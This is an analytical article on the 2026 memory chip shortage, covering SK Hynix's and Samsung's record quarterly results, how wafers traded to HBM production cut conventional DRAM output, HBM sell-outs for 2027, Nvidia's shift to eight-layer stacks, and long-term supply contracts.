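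The published trade ratios come from Micron. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that Sumit Sadana, an executive vice president, said in August that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of conventional DDR memory. Sadana expected the ratio to worsen to nearly four to one by HBM4E. A June note by S&P Global (2026) reports that another Micron executive, Manish Bhatia, said HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit and that the ratio rises with each generation. The ratios at Samsung and SK Hynix may differ somewhat, since each company has its own chip designs and yields.

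Samsung gave no figure for the ratio in October, but it expects the ratio to rise for two reasons. Its HBM4E and HBM5 chips will be larger than the previous generation's, so fewer will fit on a wafer. They will also have many more layers of metal wiring, which add process steps, so a fab with the same machines will complete fewer wafers per month.

Suppose a maker has 100 wafers and uses 20 of them for HBM, at a ratio of three to one. If a wafer of conventional DRAM counts as one unit of bits, an HBM wafer yields a third of a unit, and the total is

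80 + 20 ÷ 3 = 86.7 units.

The maker then moves 10 more wafers to HBM. Total output falls 7.7%, to 70 + 30 ÷ 3 = 80 units, although the fab processes as many wafers as before. The table also shows this calculation for a ratio of four to one.

| Wafers for HBM | Trade ratio | HBM bits | Conventional bits | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 to 1 | 6.7 | 80 | 86.7 | – |
| 30 | 3 to 1 | 10.0 | 70 | 80.0 | −7.7% |
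| 20 | 4 to 1 | 5.0 | 80 | 85.0 | −1.9% |
| 30 | 4 to 1 | 7.5 | 70 | 77.5 | −10.6% |

If the ratio worsens while the maker moves the wafers, the maker uses 50% more wafers for HBM but gets only 12.5% more HBM bits. Phone makers, PC makers and other buyers then have 12.5% less conventional DRAM to share.

The number of wafers in this example is illustrative, not an estimate of any company's production. The loss also depends on how much the mix changes. If the maker still used 30 of its 100 wafers for HBM the following year and the ratio stayed the same, its total output would not fall again.

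### Growth in 2027

SK Hynix's forecast for 2027 reflects all these effects. The company expects the demand that the market can meet to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s for DRAM and the high teens for NAND flash, close to what it expected for 2026. So it does not expect supply to grow faster, even though M15X will be full and makers are spending far more than in 2025.

Output growth of 25% a year, though fast for most industries, is below the 60% rise in cloud spending that TrendForce forecasts. Part of that rise may only pay for higher prices, but the gap still suggests why SK Hynix expects to leave orders unfilled.

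The trade ratio makes 25% harder to reach. If the whole industry changed its mix as in the example, at three to one, it would have to raise output from wafers and finer processes by

1.25 ÷ 0.923 − 1 = 35%

to ship 25% more DRAM. HBM bits would then roughly double, while conventional DRAM would grow by about 18%.

Much of the growth for 2027 may already be in place when the year begins. SK Hynix expects its DRAM shipments to rise by around 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026, as it makes more HBM4 at M15X and expands its 1c process. Suppose it shipped 100 units in each of the first two quarters. Shipments grew by about 10% in the third quarter, so it would have shipped 110 units then and would ship about 138 in the fourth, for a total of roughly 448. If it kept shipping 138 units a quarter throughout 2027, it would ship about 550 that year, 23% more than in 2026.

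The same calculation for Samsung, with growth of 4% in the third quarter and 17.5% in the fourth, gives about 15%. These figures are rough because the first-quarter shipments are an assumption and some of the fourth-quarter growth may come from inventory. Output rises in steps as new fabs fill up, so an annual growth rate can obscure how little it rises between steps. After M15X, the next DRAM fabs with published dates start up around the middle of 2027 and will need several more quarters to add much output.

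Micron's DRAM forecast is slightly lower than SK Hynix's. Micron expects the industry's shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq, and expects supply to remain short in both years. At 22% a year, the industry would ship about 49% more DRAM bits in 2028 than in 2026.

Micron and SK Hynix disagree more about NAND flash. According to 鲍, Micron expects growth in the mid-20s percent in both 2027 and 2028, while SK Hynix expects only the high teens in 2027. If their exact forecasts for 2027 were 25% and 18%, Micron's would mean about 6% more NAND that year than SK Hynix's, from the same starting point. Even so, Micron expects NAND to stay in short supply through 2028.

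## How rising prices produced the record quarter

SK Hynix's revenue reached 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, 328% more than a year earlier. The amount of memory it produced, measured in bits, grew far more slowly, so most of the increase came from higher prices. Higher prices add little to a memory maker's costs, so nearly all of the extra revenue became profit. Operating profit, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, rose 632% to 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion).

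### Fixed costs and an 80% margin

The table's 2025 figures come from SK hynix's release for that quarter, the second-quarter 2026 figures from Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the latest figures from SK hynix's October release. Operating costs are revenue minus operating profit.

| Trillion won | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.4 | 79.3 | 104.6 |
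| Operating costs | 13.1 | 18.8 | 21.3 |
| Operating profit | 11.4 | 60.5 | 83.3 |
| Operating margin | 47% | 76% | 80% |
| Net profit | 12.6 | 93.9 | 39.8 |

Most of a fab's costs stay the same whatever its chips sell for. The owner has already paid for the building and machines, and spreads that expense over several years as depreciation. The fab also needs the same staff, electricity, gases and blank wafers whether chip prices are high or low. According to 董, depreciation and amortization came to 4.3 trillion won in the quarter, a fifth of SK Hynix's operating costs.

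Suppose a memory maker has revenue of 100 and costs of 53, roughly SK Hynix's position in the third quarter of 2025. If its prices triple and it ships the same number of bits, revenue rises to 300 while costs stay at 53. Profit rises from 47 to 247, and the margin from 47% to 82%. If it instead opened a second, identical fab and sold twice as much at the old price, revenue and costs would double and the margin would stay at 47%.

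SK Hynix's year looks much more like the first case. Its revenue rose by 80.2 trillion won and its costs by 8.2 trillion, so about 90% of the extra revenue became operating profit. Staff bonuses may explain much of the rise in costs. A September 2025 wage agreement set the bonus pool at 10% of annual operating profit. Ten percent of the latest quarter's profit is 8.3 trillion won, up from 1.1 trillion a year earlier.

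Few people expected prices to rise this far. In November 2025, the brokerage Kiwoom Securities (키움증권, 2025) forecast that SK Hynix would ship 17% more DRAM in 2026 at an average price 35% higher, and would earn about 80 trillion won in operating profit for the year. SK Hynix earned more than that in the third quarter alone. Kiwoom had expected DRAM shipments that quarter to be 14% higher than a year earlier. If the company's total shipments grew at that rate, its average price must have risen to about 3.7 times its earlier level (4.28 ÷ 1.14), exchange rates aside.

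### SK Hynix's growth since the second quarter

SK Hynix's revenue rose 32% between the second and third quarters. The company shipped about 10% more DRAM bits and slightly fewer NAND bits, while its average selling prices rose by a high-20s percentage for DRAM and a mid-20s percentage for NAND.

Brokers' estimates in Korean put the price increase in the high 20s of percent for DRAM and the mid-20s for NAND (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 4분기 영업이익 100兆↑…줄지어 전망 상향*). 董's transcript is an AI translation, and its wording for DRAM could be mistaken for a rise of "about 20%". But the transcript also describes the DRAM increase as close to the previous quarter's, which 한 (2026), an analyst at SK Securities, put at 30%.

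We can convert these percentages into won using each product's second-quarter revenue. 한 estimated that DRAM earned an operating profit of 46 trillion won at a 79% margin, and NAND 14 trillion won at 69%. That implies revenue of about 58 trillion won from DRAM and 20 trillion won from NAND. In the table, we assume that DRAM prices rose 28%, NAND prices rose 25%, and NAND shipments fell 2%.

| Trillion won | DRAM | NAND flash | Whole company |
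|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q2 2026 | 58.2 | 20.3 | 79.3 |
| Change in volume, at Q2 prices | +5.8 | −0.4 | +5.4 |
| Change in average price | +17.9 | +5.0 | +22.9 |
| Stronger won, and rounding | | | −3.0 |
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | | | 104.6 |

Higher average prices therefore added about four times as much revenue as higher volume did. The calculation also rules out the 20% reading of the transcript. If both prices had risen by only 20%, revenue would have been less than 102 trillion won, even before any exchange-rate loss.

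The last adjustment is needed because memory makers set most of their prices in dollars, but SK Hynix reports in won. When the won strengthens, each dollar of sales converts to fewer won. Most of the company's costs are in won and don't fall with revenue, so operating profit falls too.

The brokerage Yuanta, cited by 박, estimated that the stronger won cost 5 to 6 trillion won, more than the 3 trillion in the table. Rounding can explain most of the difference. For example, one more percentage point of DRAM price growth would add about 0.6 trillion won to expected revenue, and one more point of DRAM volume growth would add about 0.7 trillion. The table is precise enough to show that price mattered much more than volume, but not to measure the currency effect.

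Higher prices also explain why the results beat expectations. Brokers had forecast revenue of 98.2 trillion won and operating profit of 77.0 trillion, according to Nam. In July, SK Hynix had told investors to expect about 10% growth in DRAM shipments and a small rise in NAND, according to Dolphin Research's *SK hynix (Trans)* (2026). DRAM shipments matched that guidance and NAND shipments fell short of it, so the 6.4 trillion won of revenue above the brokers' forecast can't have come from volume.

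### Samsung's quarter

Samsung's revenue rose 127% from a year earlier to 195.3 trillion won, and its operating profit rose 783% to 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion). The chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of that profit, or 99%. Samsung's displays, car electronics and audio products made small profits that slightly exceeded a loss on phones, televisions and appliances.

Samsung's chip division had a margin of 72%, compared with SK Hynix's 80%, but not all of the division's business is memory. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of its 147.1 trillion won in revenue, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026). The margin on memory was about 76% (106.5 ÷ 140.7) if the other chip businesses together broke even, and higher if they lost money.

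Samsung's operating profit rose 20%, from 89.5 trillion won in the second quarter, despite a larger currency loss than SK Hynix's. The stronger won reduced Samsung's profit by about 10 trillion won compared with the second quarter, according to 黄. Without the currency effect, profit would have risen by about 31%.

Samsung's average prices rose by 20% for DRAM and almost 10% for NAND, both smaller increases than SK Hynix's. The gap in NAND is partly due to SK Hynix's shift towards expensive enterprise SSDs.

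The effect of price is clearer over a longer period. A rise of about 270% means that Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was 3.7 times its 2025 average. Its memory revenue in those nine months was 336.3 trillion won, according to 박, compared with 104.1 trillion in all of 2025. Per quarter, that is an increase from 26.0 trillion to 112.1 trillion, or 4.3 times as much. Shipments must therefore have grown by only about

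4.31 ÷ 3.70 − 1 = 16%.

At 2025 prices, the same shipments would have earned Samsung about 30 trillion won a quarter instead of 112 trillion.

Swings in the won can't explain why Micron's revenue also more than quadrupled in the year to June, because Micron reports in dollars.

### Contract prices and spot prices

An average selling price can rise even when no individual product gets more expensive. Suppose a maker sells 80% of its bits at $1 and 20% at $3, for an average of $1.40. If the $3 product's share grows to 30% and both prices stay the same, the average rises 14% to $1.60. SK Hynix began full-scale shipments of HBM4 in the third quarter, and HBM4 sells for more than the previous generation. The 28% rise in its average selling price therefore reflects both higher prices and a more expensive mix of products.

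Independent price surveys help to separate the two. They usually track both contract and spot prices. Memory makers negotiate contract prices with large customers such as PC makers and cloud companies, often for a month or a quarter at a time. Spot prices are what buyers pay distributors and traders for chips they want immediately. Most memory sells under contract, so contract prices affect the memory makers' revenue much more.

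Spot prices are more volatile than contract prices because the spot market is small and its prices change daily. They also often change direction first. If chips become cheaper on the spot market than under contract, large customers have a reason to hold out for a lower price in the next negotiation. But spot prices can also rise or fall because traders are building up or selling off their stocks, so a short-lived move is a poor guide to what a cloud company will pay.

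Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 13% to 18% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in *삼성전자, 영업익 100조 '新기록'…글로벌 테크기업 새 역사 썼다* (권, 2026). Prices therefore rose across the market, but by less than SK Hynix's average increase. If the company's DRAM prices had risen by 15.5%, the middle of TrendForce's range, they would have added about 10 trillion won to revenue instead of the 17.9 trillion in the table. The other 8 trillion or so would have come from selling more expensive products, including HBM4, or from getting higher prices than the rest of the market.

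The second quarter may have been different. In May, 하나증권 (2026), or Hana Securities, reported that prices of DRAM for phones were rising by a further 40% to 50% or more, but SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by only 30% that quarter. HBM could account for some of this gap, because makers negotiate its price with their main customers for a year at a time, so it doesn't follow the market each quarter. An average that includes a lot of HBM can lag when the market jumps, then rise quickly when a new generation of HBM arrives at a higher price.

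Brokers expect smaller price rises in the fourth quarter. Hana forecasts increases of 10% for SK Hynix's DRAM and 7% for its NAND, according to 박. With the growth of around 25% that the company expects in DRAM shipments, its DRAM revenue would rise by

1.25 × 1.10 − 1 = 38%,

before any change in the exchange rate. That is close to the third quarter's growth, but with more of it coming from volume than from price. SK Hynix can keep raising its profit for a while as price growth slows, because each extra bit now sells for far more than it costs to make. Four of the brokers' forecasts for its fourth-quarter operating profit range from 102 trillion to 118 trillion won.

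### Why SK Hynix's net profit fell

SK Hynix's net profit fell 58% from the second quarter to 39.8 trillion won, even though its operating profit was a record. Unlike operating profit, net profit takes into account taxes and gains or losses from outside the main business, such as changes in the value of investments.

In the third quarter, SK Hynix lost 11.6 trillion won on exchange rates and wrote down its investments by 22.9 trillion. Other items brought in about 1.9 trillion, so the total loss outside the main business was 32.6 trillion. Subtracting this from operating profit left 50.7 trillion before tax, and the tax was about 10.9 trillion.

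The 11.6 trillion won is separate from the reduction in operating profit that Yuanta estimated. SK Hynix holds dollars, and its customers owe it more dollars, all of which it has to restate in won at the end of each quarter. If the dollar fell from 1,450 won to 1,350, a balance of $10 billion would drop from 14.5 trillion won to 13.5 trillion, and the company would record a loss of 1 trillion won without having spent anything.

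A write-down records that an investment has lost value, whether or not the company sells it. The largest part of the write-down probably came from SK Hynix's investment in Kioxia. Memory companies' shares had fallen sharply since the middle of the year.

The comparison with the second quarter also exaggerates the fall. Large investment gains raised net profit that quarter to 93.9 trillion won, more than the company's revenue of 79.3 trillion. *SK하이닉스, 순이익 58% 급감···환차손·2분기 투자이익 기저효과* (신, 2026) lists those gains as a main reason for the drop, along with the exchange rate and the write-downs.

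Without the currency losses and write-downs, SK Hynix would have made about 85 trillion won before tax. At the same tax rate, its net profit would have been about 67 trillion won, still 29% below the second quarter's. By this rough calculation, about half of the fall in net profit came from new losses and half from the absence of the earlier gains.

Cash gives a better idea of how the business did. SK Hynix had 114.5 trillion won in cash at the end of September, 26.5 trillion more than three months earlier, and had also repaid 2.8 trillion won of debt.

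### What the companies will do with the money

SK Hynix is increasing its investment, but it plans to return around 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, about twice the high-40-trillion won it will spend on buildings and equipment. At least 30 trillion will be cash dividends. More than 60 trillion will go towards buying back and cancelling shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the company. Nam reports that SK Hynix had already completed 40 trillion won of those purchases, and that its board approved another 20 trillion on 28 October.

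SK Hynix's third-quarter dividend is 20,000 won a share, or 14 trillion won in total. Half of it is a special payment from gains on the company's investment in Kioxia. 권 and 박 report that SK Hynix plans to pass most of those gains on to shareholders, and will add a further payment to the year-end dividend once it knows the final return. These special payments don't depend on memory prices the way the company's other profits do, and shareholders can't expect them every year.

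SK Hynix will also have to pay for growth at Solidigm, its American maker of storage drives. Solidigm had considered selling shares to outside investors to help finance new capacity, but it dropped the plan in October after markets became volatile and chip companies' shares fell. According to 董, SK Hynix's chief executive said outside money would have reduced the amount the parent company had to invest and left it more to return to shareholders.

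Samsung expects to return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, compared with planned capital spending of 84.4 trillion. It has already paid or scheduled 35 trillion of these returns, including a third-quarter dividend of about 30 trillion won, or 4,601 won a share. The remaining 55 to 75 trillion will go to dividends and a large program of share buybacks and cancellations. Samsung's board will set the final amount in late January 2027, when it also plans to adopt a new policy on returns.

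Together, the two companies plan to return 190 to 210 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and to invest about 130 trillion. One reason they plan to invest less than they return is that new fabs take a long time to build. Another is caution. SK Hynix said it would install equipment and expand production in line with demand, which protects its profits if demand weakens but means record earnings won't automatically make output grow as fast as possible.

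## How the 2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory sold out

By the end of October 2026, Samsung had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it expected to supply in 2027, and SK Hynix had agreed volumes and prices for that year with its main customers. HBM sells this far ahead because it takes a long time to make, and because an AI accelerator, the processor that runs a model, works only with HBM that its designer has tested and approved.

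### Inside a stack

A current HBM4 stack has 12 DRAM chips, each holding 3 GB, for a total of 36 GB. The maker grinds each chip thinner than a sheet of paper and connects it to the chips above and below through thousands of copper-filled holes in the silicon. A chip called the base die sits under the DRAM and passes data between the layers and the accelerator. The stacks and the accelerator sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab full of wiring.

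The base die in HBM3E mainly passed signals along, according to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. SK Hynix used to make its own base dies, but for HBM4 it uses a process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that can fit more complex circuits, as 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in its own 4-nanometer process. Some customers now want their own circuits in the base die, which would make the stack hard to sell to anyone else.

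Makers test the chips before stacking them, and spare connections can replace a few faulty ones. But the maker bonds the layers permanently, and the upper layers get their power and data through the lower ones. If one layer fails in a way that the spares can't fix, the maker can't remove it without wrecking its neighbors and has to scrap the whole stack. In the earlier example, where each chip has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 114 out of 1,000 twelve-layer stacks fail. Those stacks contain 1,368 DRAM chips, of which only about 120 are faulty.

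Taller stacks are also harder to cool and more likely to warp. SK Hynix focused on these two problems at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to 이 (2026) in *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시*.

### Qualification

An accelerator's designer first sets requirements for speed, heat and size. Memory makers send samples, which the designer tests separately and then in a finished package beside the processor. A maker whose samples fail has to change its design and try again. The designer tests carefully because a stack that fails after assembly can ruin a package containing a very expensive processor and several good stacks.

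HBM4 shows how long this can take. In the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, raised its required speed to more than 11 gigabits per second per data line. All three HBM makers had to modify their designs, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026). Problems with data signals then delayed the approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 and pushed its full-scale production into the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce said in June that SK Hynix had moved some of the capacity this left idle to server DDR5 and LPDDR5. Nvidia has since lowered its speed requirement, according to Schilling's *Für Vera Rubin* (2026).

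Memory makers and their customers usually agree on the volume and price of high-bandwidth memory for each calendar year during the year before. They agree early because the customer has to order processors and packaging to match, and the maker needs months to process and stack the chips. These yearly deals are separate from the multi-year contracts that cover other memory, according to an estimate of Samsung's 2027 sales by the brokerage KB Securities.

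### Samsung's sell-out

권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"* that Samsung sold its 2027 HBM at its target prices and that major customers kept asking for more. Samsung did not disclose the prices, so outsiders can't tell how ambitious the target was.

Samsung's statement that its 2027 supply had sold out covered all of its HBM, though some reports, including HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), mention only HBM4. The sold-out supply includes HBM4E, which Samsung plans to start mass-producing in the first half of 2027 and to expand in the second half. Samsung has therefore sold some memory it does not yet make in volume. If HBM4E yields fall short of the plan, Samsung may have to deliver late or offer HBM4 instead.

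SK Hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM had sold out every year since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily. When demand is strong, a maker that negotiates a full year's output in advance will normally have nothing left by the time the year starts. The continued requests are better evidence of a shortage than the sell-out, because they came from customers who already knew the 2027 prices.

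Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the second quarter to the third, when it reached about 60% of the company's HBM sales. Much of that growth replaced sales of older HBM. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung's total HBM revenue rose 33%, to $8.7 billion. On that estimate, HBM4 revenue rose from at most $1.7 billion to about $5.2 billion, while revenue from older generations fell from at least $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

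SK Hynix's Woo Hyun Kim said on 28 October that the company had finished talks with major customers on HBM volumes and prices for 2027 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). 이데일리's *HBM4 연말 풀캐파 도달…HBM4 12단 공급 진행중* (2026), a live note from the call, says the terms were still being finalized. That is probably a mistake, because the fuller reports of the call, including 董's transcript, agree with 박.

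### Has Samsung overtaken SK Hynix?

SK Hynix dominated HBM3E, but estimates differ on whether it still leads the HBM market. The table uses figures from 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, and Micron's share from EconoTimes (2026), *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue, Q1 2026 (Counterpoint) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
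| Share of revenue, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint) | 33% | 50% | 18% |
| Revenue, Q3 2026 (Bernstein) | $8.7 billion | $7.6 billion | – |
| Share of bits, 2027 (UBS forecast) | 41% | 39% | – |

Bernstein's figures put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current HBM boom, but they don't match those of Counterpoint, a market research firm. Bernstein estimates that SK Hynix's HBM revenue grew 11% in the third quarter. Its figures imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, at $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, whereas Counterpoint had SK Hynix about 50% ahead. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's second-quarter shares still leaves SK Hynix about 27% ahead in the third quarter.

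Bernstein worked indirectly, from South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company produces or packages its HBM. HBM exports from SK Hynix's regions almost doubled between August and September, but goods that leave a factory late in a quarter may not count as revenue until the next one.

Samsung claimed only that it appeared to have reached its goal of an HBM share equal to its share of the whole DRAM market. TrendForce put Samsung's DRAM share at 37.8% for the third quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). If Samsung had 38% of HBM revenue and Micron kept its 18%, SK Hynix would have had 44%. Samsung would have led with 38% only if Micron's share had risen above 24%. Samsung may have exceeded its goal, but its statement alone doesn't show that it passed SK Hynix.

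SK Hynix answered that its yields in both chip production and packaging were among the best in the industry, 권 and 박 report. It also said its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan, so it raised its target. It gave no percentages, so the comparison with rivals can't be checked. Its HBM4 sales started later than Samsung's. SK Hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter, while HBM4 already made up most of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third.

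Forecasts for 2027 favor Samsung, though UBS's does so only narrowly. Counterpoint also expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier that year, after customers gave good feedback on its HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

### Why HBM prices are going up

Leading the HBM market is worth less than it was a year ago because HBM now makes up a smaller share of DRAM revenue. In the third quarter, that share was only about 12% at Samsung and 14% at SK Hynix, based on Bernstein's estimates and TrendForce's DRAM totals. HBM revenue across the industry almost doubled in a year, according to Counterpoint research reported by 凤凰网, but total DRAM revenue grew to nearly five times its earlier level because conventional DRAM prices rose so fast.

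HBM prices could not keep up because makers had fixed many of them before the surge. A rough calculation shows how far they fell behind. If Micron's share was still 18%, Bernstein's estimates for the other two companies imply total HBM revenue of about $20 billion in the quarter. TrendForce forecast shipments of a little over 30 billion gigabits for 2026, or about 7.5 billion a quarter. The average price of HBM was then about

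$20 billion ÷ 7.5 billion = $2.70 per gigabit.

Counterpoint puts the average price of all DRAM at $1.90. HBM therefore sold for about 1.4 times as much per bit, although a maker gives up roughly three bits of conventional DRAM to produce one bit of HBM. HBM would have had to sell for about $5.70 to earn the same revenue per wafer. The shipment estimate is old and may be too low, but a higher estimate would make the calculated price of HBM even lower.

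This gave the makers a strong position in the talks for 2027. If a customer rejected their HBM price, the makers could use the wafers for server DRAM instead and make more money, as TrendForce pointed out in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. Kim said SK Hynix's 2027 terms fully reflect the higher value of HBM4 and will significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM.

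### From stacks to accelerators

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the accelerator in its Vera Rubin systems, went into mass production in mid-2026 with 288 GB of HBM4 in eight 36 GB stacks. The stacks are part of the GPU's package, so Nvidia can't ship a GPU with seven and add the eighth later.

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 of these GPUs, so it needs 576 stacks, made from 6,912 good DRAM chips and holding almost 21 TB in total. With 5,760 good chips, Nvidia could equip only 60 GPUs, however many processors it had ready.

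TrendForce expects total HBM shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027, to about 45 to 48 billion gigabits if its 2026 forecast is right. That would be enough for at most about 20 million GPUs with 288 GB each. The actual number of accelerators will differ because they vary in how much HBM they use.

HBM appears to have already limited Rubin production. The American investment bank KeyBanc cut its forecast for Rubin output from 2 million GPUs to 1.5 million because of HBM4 delays, according to *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, an undated summary on an investor website.

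### From twelve layers to eight

Designers can also stretch the supply by using less HBM in each accelerator. In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply more eight-layer HBM4 for Vera Rubin. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, packaging yields and the tight supply.

Nvidia was also reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra, the successor due in the second half of 2027. It had planned to use twelve-layer HBM4E, but *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (TrendForce, 2026) reported that Nvidia was also evaluating eight-layer HBM4E and eight- and twelve-layer HBM4. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reported that some samples had 192 GB or 256 GB per GPU, compared with the 1 TB that Nvidia first announced for a larger package.

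The two sample sizes are consistent with eight stacks of eight layers, using 3 GB chips in the first case and 4 GB chips in the second. The table assumes these configurations and shows what Nvidia could do with 288 million GB of HBM, enough for a million of today's Rubin GPUs.

| Type of stack | HBM per GPU | GPUs from 288 million GB | HBM needed for 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4E | 384 GB | 0.75 million | 384 million GB |
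| 12-layer HBM4 | 288 GB | 1 million | 288 million GB |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 256 GB | 1.13 million | 256 million GB |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 192 GB | 1.5 million | 192 million GB |

Shorter stacks don't have to be slower, because the data lines run through the base die and a stack has the same number of them whether it has eight layers or twelve. But shorter stacks leave the GPU less room for KV caches. Eight Rubin GPUs with 288 GB each could hold the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example and 66 caches of 33 GB. With 192 GB each, they could hold the model and only 42 caches.

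SK Hynix attributes the shift from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks to the shortage. On its October call, it said customers have to build as many AI systems as they can from a limited supply, and that using fewer layers per stack gives them more stacks from the same total capacity (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*). It said requests for HBM were more than twice what it could supply, and that its long-term demand forecast had not changed.

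The last two columns of the table show when this reading holds. If HBM limits GPU production, Nvidia buys all the HBM it can get and builds more GPUs, so the memory makers sell as many bits as before. If something else is the limit, such as packaging or electricity, Nvidia needs a third less HBM when it moves from twelve layers to eight within the same generation. It would have to build 50% more GPUs to use as much HBM as before.

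SK Hynix also said that larger chips would make up for much of the lost capacity. This is true of a move from twelve-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E, which reduces the memory per GPU by only 11%. But the claim doesn't apply to eight-layer HBM4, and it relies on comparing Rubin Ultra with today's product instead of with the twelve-layer HBM4E that Nvidia had planned to buy.

Some evidence counts against SK Hynix's reading. TrendForce says Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster data transfer, with higher GPU shipments a secondary priority. KeyBanc expected the packaging capacity available to Nvidia to grow by 29% in 2027. If Nvidia could build only 29% more GPUs of the same size and switched them all from twelve-layer to eight-layer HBM4, its HBM purchases would fall by 14% (1.29 × 8 ÷ 12 = 0.86). *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026)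 also links the change to rising memory prices, which suggests that some customers are choosing to buy less at the new price.

But the evidence from after the reported changes supports SK Hynix. Samsung's customers were still asking for more HBM in late October, more than two months after Nvidia began testing smaller configurations. Even after accounting for those tests, TrendForce expected 2027 shipments to fall short of demand. It had also found that Nvidia planned to ship more Vera Rubin modules but halved the LPDDR5X on each because its suppliers had not allocated it enough (TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration*, 2026).

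SK Hynix is also preparing to make more stacks. The same number of DRAM chips makes 50% more eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones, which requires 50% more base dies and more packaging work. The company said its production plan already allowed for this. In November, equipment suppliers said SK Hynix was discussing orders for more HBM4 packaging and testing machines, to start running in the first half of 2027 (권, 2026, *"AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고"…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*).

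Customers requested more than double the supply, so requests could fall a long way and still exceed it. But customers may have inflated their requests, or asked Samsung and Micron for some of the same memory. If requests were exactly twice the supply and every customer moved from twelve layers to eight without building more accelerators, requests would fall to 1.33 times the supply, still a shortage. If customers had also asked for a third more than they needed, demand would just match supply.

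Such a complete switch is unlikely, since some customers will keep taller stacks and others will use the saved memory to build more accelerators. In 2027, the move to eight layers is more likely to spread the same HBM over more accelerators than to leave memory makers with unsold stock. But it shows that customers can manage with less HBM per accelerator when it is scarce and expensive, so their original plans are a poor guide to how much they will buy.

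## How the long-term supply agreements work

A long-term supply agreement (LTA) commits a customer to buy, and a maker to supply, set volumes of memory over several years. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have all signed LTAs with their largest customers. These contracts are better evidence of a lasting shortage than customers' requests are, because customers pay partly in advance. But they protect the makers only if customers keep paying after prices fall.

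### SK Hynix and "effectively sold out"

SK Hynix has signed long-term supply agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies. It had about ten in July, according to its second-quarter release. *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026) quotes the October call as saying that the contracts usually last five years and that SK Hynix is already discussing extensions with some customers. The contracts cover more than half of its total capacity in 2027 and 2028.

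Prices follow the market within a range that SK Hynix agrees with each customer. Suppose the range for a memory module is $80 to $120. If the market price is $100, the customer pays $100. If it rises to $150, the customer pays only $120, and if it falls to $40, the customer still pays $80. Customers also pay deposits, which are meant to ensure that they order what they planned to buy. SK Hynix has disclosed neither its price ranges nor the size of the deposits.

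SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 when Giuni Lee, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked what the contracts meant. That claim counts volumes still under negotiation. 권 and 박 quote the full sentence, but *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) gives a shorter quotation that mentions only the contracts, which makes the claim sound firmer than it was.

Customers have signed long-term agreements (LTAs) for just over half of the memory SK Hynix can make in 2028, a figure that does not cover NAND flash. The company expects to sell the rest to customers that have shown it specific purchase plans but have not signed an LTA. Its 2027 sales are more certain because it has also agreed on that year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers. It has not said how much of its 2029 output is under contract.

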